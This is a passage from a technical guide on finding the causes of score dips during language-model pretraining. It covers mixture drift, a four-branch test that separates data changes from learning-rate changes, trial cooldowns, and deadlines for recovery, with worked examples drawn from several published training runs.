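In the earlier example, where a mixture of 60% web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics runs out of mathematics, *D* is 6.7 + 3.3 + 10 = 20 percentage points. *Daedalus-150M* (2026) reports a drift of 10.42 points, up from 9.94 before its developers resumed an interrupted run with a slightly smaller copy of the corpus. They had set a limit of 10 points in advance, so they reported the breach and named drift as a possible cause of any poor scores later.

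Counting tokens won't reveal bad text in a source that makes up the right share of the mixture. During two pilot runs for 801, the developers gave the models greetings and ordinary questions and looked for strange replies. When asked for a dinner recommendation, one model produced a multiple-choice question about whether a sentence made sense. The developers searched all 1,053 parts of their data for similar text and traced the reply to a poorly filtered set of synthetic questions.

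### The four-branch test

If the data and the learning rate changed at the same step, developers can't separate their effects from records alone. They can separate them by training four short branches from the last checkpoint before the dip. One keeps the old data and learning-rate schedule, one changes only the data, one changes only the schedule, and one changes both. Everything else must be the same in all four, including the text length, batch size, code and handling of the optimiser's state.

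Suppose the score was 60 before the switch, and the branches score as follows after 20 billion tokens. The numbers are invented.

| | Old learning rate | New learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 61 | 58 |
| New data | 57 | 50 |

The main effect of the data is the average score with new data minus the average with old data:

$$\frac{57+50}{2} - \frac{61+58}{2} = -6$$

The main effect of the learning rate is

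$$\frac{58+50}{2} - \frac{61+57}{2} = -5$$

The interaction shows whether the new learning rate does more harm with the new data than with the old:

$$(50-57) - (58-61) = -4$$

Changing only the data lowers the score by 4 points, and changing only the learning rate lowers it by 3. If the effects added up, the branch with both changes would score 61 − 4 − 3 = 54. It scores 50, so combining the changes lowers the score by another 4 points. This could happen if a higher learning rate makes each update towards the new data larger. Delaying either change would then avoid more of the drop than that change causes on its own.

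Noise affects the interaction most. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, each main effect also has a standard error of 1 point, but the interaction's standard error is 2 points. The main effects in the example are then five or six standard errors from zero, while the interaction is only two. Developers should average several late checkpoints from each branch, or repeat the branches with different data orders, before relying on the interaction.

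*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) separates the same two influences in a formula for the loss. For a model that continues on its old data, the predicted loss is

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

where $S_1$ is the sum of all learning rates so far, $S_2$ grows when the rate falls and shrinks when it rises, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. Raising the rate therefore increases the predicted loss at first, even if the data stay the same. The branch with old data and the new rate measures this effect directly, without relying on the formula.

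The branch with both changes should reproduce the original fall. If it doesn't, the cause is probably something the branches left out, such as the order of the data or a hardware fault. For example, the Greek-English speech recogniser was trained on examples ordered from easy to hard, and its loss jumped sixfold partway through. Its developers restarted training three times, blaming a different bug each time, before they tried the same data in random order. The jump didn't return, so the ordering was the cause.

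Even experienced developers can leave out the control. Marin's developers write in *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation* that their earlier cooldown experiments hadn't carefully controlled for the effect of changing the mixture partway through a run. They planned to compare four cooldown mixtures, including the original pretraining data.

Four branches are enough to test every combination of two changes, but four changes require 16. Starting from the full new configuration and reversing one change at a time takes only five branches, but doesn't measure how the changes interact.

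### A cooldown from inside the dip

A low score at a high learning rate may hide a skill that the model still has. To find out, developers can run a short cooldown from the lowest point of the dip and another of the same length from the checkpoint before the fall. They need both because a cooldown tends to raise any checkpoint's score. In an invented case, the earlier checkpoint goes from 60 to 64:

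| Score at the lowest point | After a cooldown | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 63.5 | almost the whole difference was hidden |
| 54 | 58 | the whole difference remains |

If the cooldowns use the old data mixture, the model may relearn a lost skill during the test. The first pair of cooldowns should therefore use the new mixture. If the gap remains, a second pair on the old mixture will show how quickly the model can relearn the skill.

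Brief fine-tuning is a version of the test that takes less compute. The 801 developers fine-tuned checkpoints on the same 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens of pretraining, the average raw score stayed near 61, while the average after two passes of fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8. In the last part of that stretch, the raw score fell by 0.65 points while the fine-tuned score rose by 0.61. *No Second Run* calls this false stagnation and warns that it could make developers stop training too early or change a recipe that is working.

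The fine-tuned scores rose from one checkpoint to the next in four of five cases, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole trend. But the developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once. The raw and fine-tuned averages also covered different benchmarks, so the model may have improved mainly on skills that the benchmarks used before fine-tuning didn't test. To examine a dip, developers should use the same benchmark before and after fine-tuning, and also fine-tune the checkpoint from before the dip.

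### Costs and blind spots

Four branches and two cooldowns, at 20 billion tokens each, use 120 billion tokens in total, or 1.2% of a 10-trillion-token run. Some developers already run experiments of this size. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face trained branches of 50 billion tokens from a checkpoint at about 7 trillion to choose data for later stages. A typical branch contained 40% old data and 60% of the dataset under test. The full run processed 11 trillion tokens in almost a month, so each branch would have taken a little over three hours on the same machines. Four branches would have used 1.8% of the run's tokens.

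Short branches can show the effect of a different learning rate fairly quickly. Before training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model on images and audio, Xu and colleagues compared peak rates by continuing an older checkpoint on unchanged data. They let the loss settle first and got a reliable result within tens of billions of tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they relied instead on small experiments, which favoured doubling the rate. That finding didn't hold at full scale, and the higher rate was one of the two faults in the run they discarded. Branches should therefore use the model that had the dip, even though a smaller one would need less compute.

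A short branch can also make a repair look better than it is. When Marin rebuilt the optimiser's state to stop its loss spikes, the gradients stayed stable for a few thousand steps and then the spikes came back. Every thousand steps used about 34 billion tokens, so a 20-billion-token branch would have ended before the spikes returned. A short branch also won't show the effect of a dataset that runs out after the branch ends.

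The main limitation of short branches is that they show the fall much better than the recovery. A branch of 20 billion tokens would have captured all of Crystal's initial drop but only about 3% of its recovery. The four-branch test can therefore identify what caused a dip without showing whether the dip will end.

### When to wait and when to intervene

The choice of remedy should depend on the cause. The following rules are inferences from the cases above.

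If the fall disappears on re-scoring, developers should fix the evaluation and leave the training alone. Waiting is also reasonable if the learning rate explains most of the fall and a trial cooldown restores the score, because the planned cooldown will probably restore it too. The main drawback is that other problems will be harder to spot from the raw scores until then.

If the new data caused the fall but are sound, developers can wait as long as the score is recovering. If they have seen the fall only in a test branch, or early enough to return to the switch without repeating much training, a softer transition is better. They could raise the share of the new data over tens of billions of tokens, or delay the rise in the learning rate. A large interaction between the data and learning-rate changes in the four-branch test would favour making them separately.

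Developers should add old data back if the loss keeps rising in a domain that lost most of its share. Waiting may not help if the new share is too small or another source takes up too much of the mixture. A dip can then become lasting, and developers can knowingly accept it. In Hugging Face's small experiments for SmolLM3, a mixture with 25% code did significantly worse on English benchmarks than one with less code. At 10% code, the English scores were no better than with no code, but the developers kept the 10% because they wanted the model to write programs.

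Changing the mixture in the middle of a stage can make the training software silently skip some documents and repeat others. Xu and colleagues' software worked out the sampling order from the complete list of datasets, so they froze the list before each stage. With software like this, developers need to start a new stage to restore old data safely.

Rewinding makes most sense when the model trained on the wrong data or the code was faulty, because waiting doesn't fix the cause. Even then, the damage has to be serious enough to justify repeating the computation. Marin went back 32,000 steps after its shuffling and contamination problems and repeated about 1.07 trillion tokens. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 from the beginning after 1 trillion tokens because the fault had affected the starting weights. It judged that the model would otherwise end up about as good as its predecessor at almost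 twice the training cost. The 801 developers, who could afford only one full run, corrected many faults during it.

### Setting a deadline for recovery

Published recovery times vary too much to give a standard waiting period.

| Run and measurement | Tokens until recovery |
|---|---|
| Marin 32B, training loss after a change to the attention layers | 6.5 to 10 billion |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, medical tests after a switch to medical text | less than 50 billion |
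| K2-V2, Countdown puzzles | at most 360 billion |
| Crystal, HellaSwag | about 650 billion |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, general text benchmarks | at most 3.6 trillion |

Of the recoveries that can be dated fairly exactly, Crystal's was the longest, taking at least 65 times as long as Marin's. Some of the spread in recovery times comes from comparing losses with benchmark scores and from infrequent testing.

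None of these developers describes setting a deadline for recovery, so the rule proposed here is an inference. Before changing the data, a team would write down which benchmarks matter, how large a drop it will act on and how many tokens it will wait for recovery. Rewinding at the deadline discards all training since the change, so the team should wait for no more tokens than it is willing to lose. For example, a team willing to lose 5% of a 1-trillion-token phase would wait at most 50 billion tokens. If the team knows the new data is corrupted, it should not wait at all.

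Missing the deadline should trigger the four-branch test and the cooldown, not an automatic rewind. With a limit of 50 billion tokens, an automatic rule would have ended Crystal's second phase early, although the HellaSwag score finished that phase 2.8 points above its old level. The speed of recovery also helps in deciding whether to wait. If a score fell by 4 points and has regained 0.5 after 50 billion tokens, a full recovery at that pace would take 400 billion in total. This is probably an underestimate, because recoveries often slow down. Waiting is therefore a poor plan if the phase has only 200 billion tokens left.

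### The checks applied to Apertus

Text scores fell by about two points in the first stage of the restarted 8-billion-parameter run that added images and audio to Apertus, and recovered by the second stage. Xu and colleagues accepted the fall as a trade-off for the new abilities. Their records are detailed enough to try most of the checks in this section.

Corrected scores for the same checkpoints are needed to know how much of the two-point fall was real, because of the conversion fault described earlier. Scores for each benchmark at neighbouring checkpoints would show whether the fall was larger than the usual noise. The published text-loss curve combines web text, mathematics and code, so it can't show which of them got worse.

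At the step where the developers changed the data mixture and the learning rate, the logs show that they also doubled the sequence length, reset the optimiser, added new kinds of token and applied weight decay to more of the model's weights. They kept the number of tokens per batch the same.

Their smaller experiments cover part of the branch test. Returning to the original peak learning rate reduced the rise in text loss but didn't eliminate it. Changing the weight-decay settings made no difference, so they ruled those out. Initially freezing everything except the token embeddings only delayed the rise.

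Xu and colleagues consider re-warming the learning rate the main cause. But re-warming should also have raised the text loss in their experiments on almost pure text, and they saw no slow rise there. Those experiments may have used a different schedule from the main run, or the slow rise may be separate from an initial jump. Training two branches of the full model would help separate the effect of re-warming from that of the new mixture. One branch would use the old text data at the re-warmed rate, and the other would use the new mixture at the low rate from the end of the previous cooldown.

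The cooldown evidence is also incomplete. The text loss dropped sharply during the final cooldown, but the developers switched to better data at the same time, so the cooldown alone may not explain the lower loss. The benchmark scores recovered earlier, while the learning rate was still at its peak, so the cooldown didn't cause their recovery. That recovery may have come from the second stage's larger share of text, from the model adapting to the new tokens, or from more training. A short cooldown from a first-stage checkpoint would have shown how much of the two-point drop was a real loss of capability.
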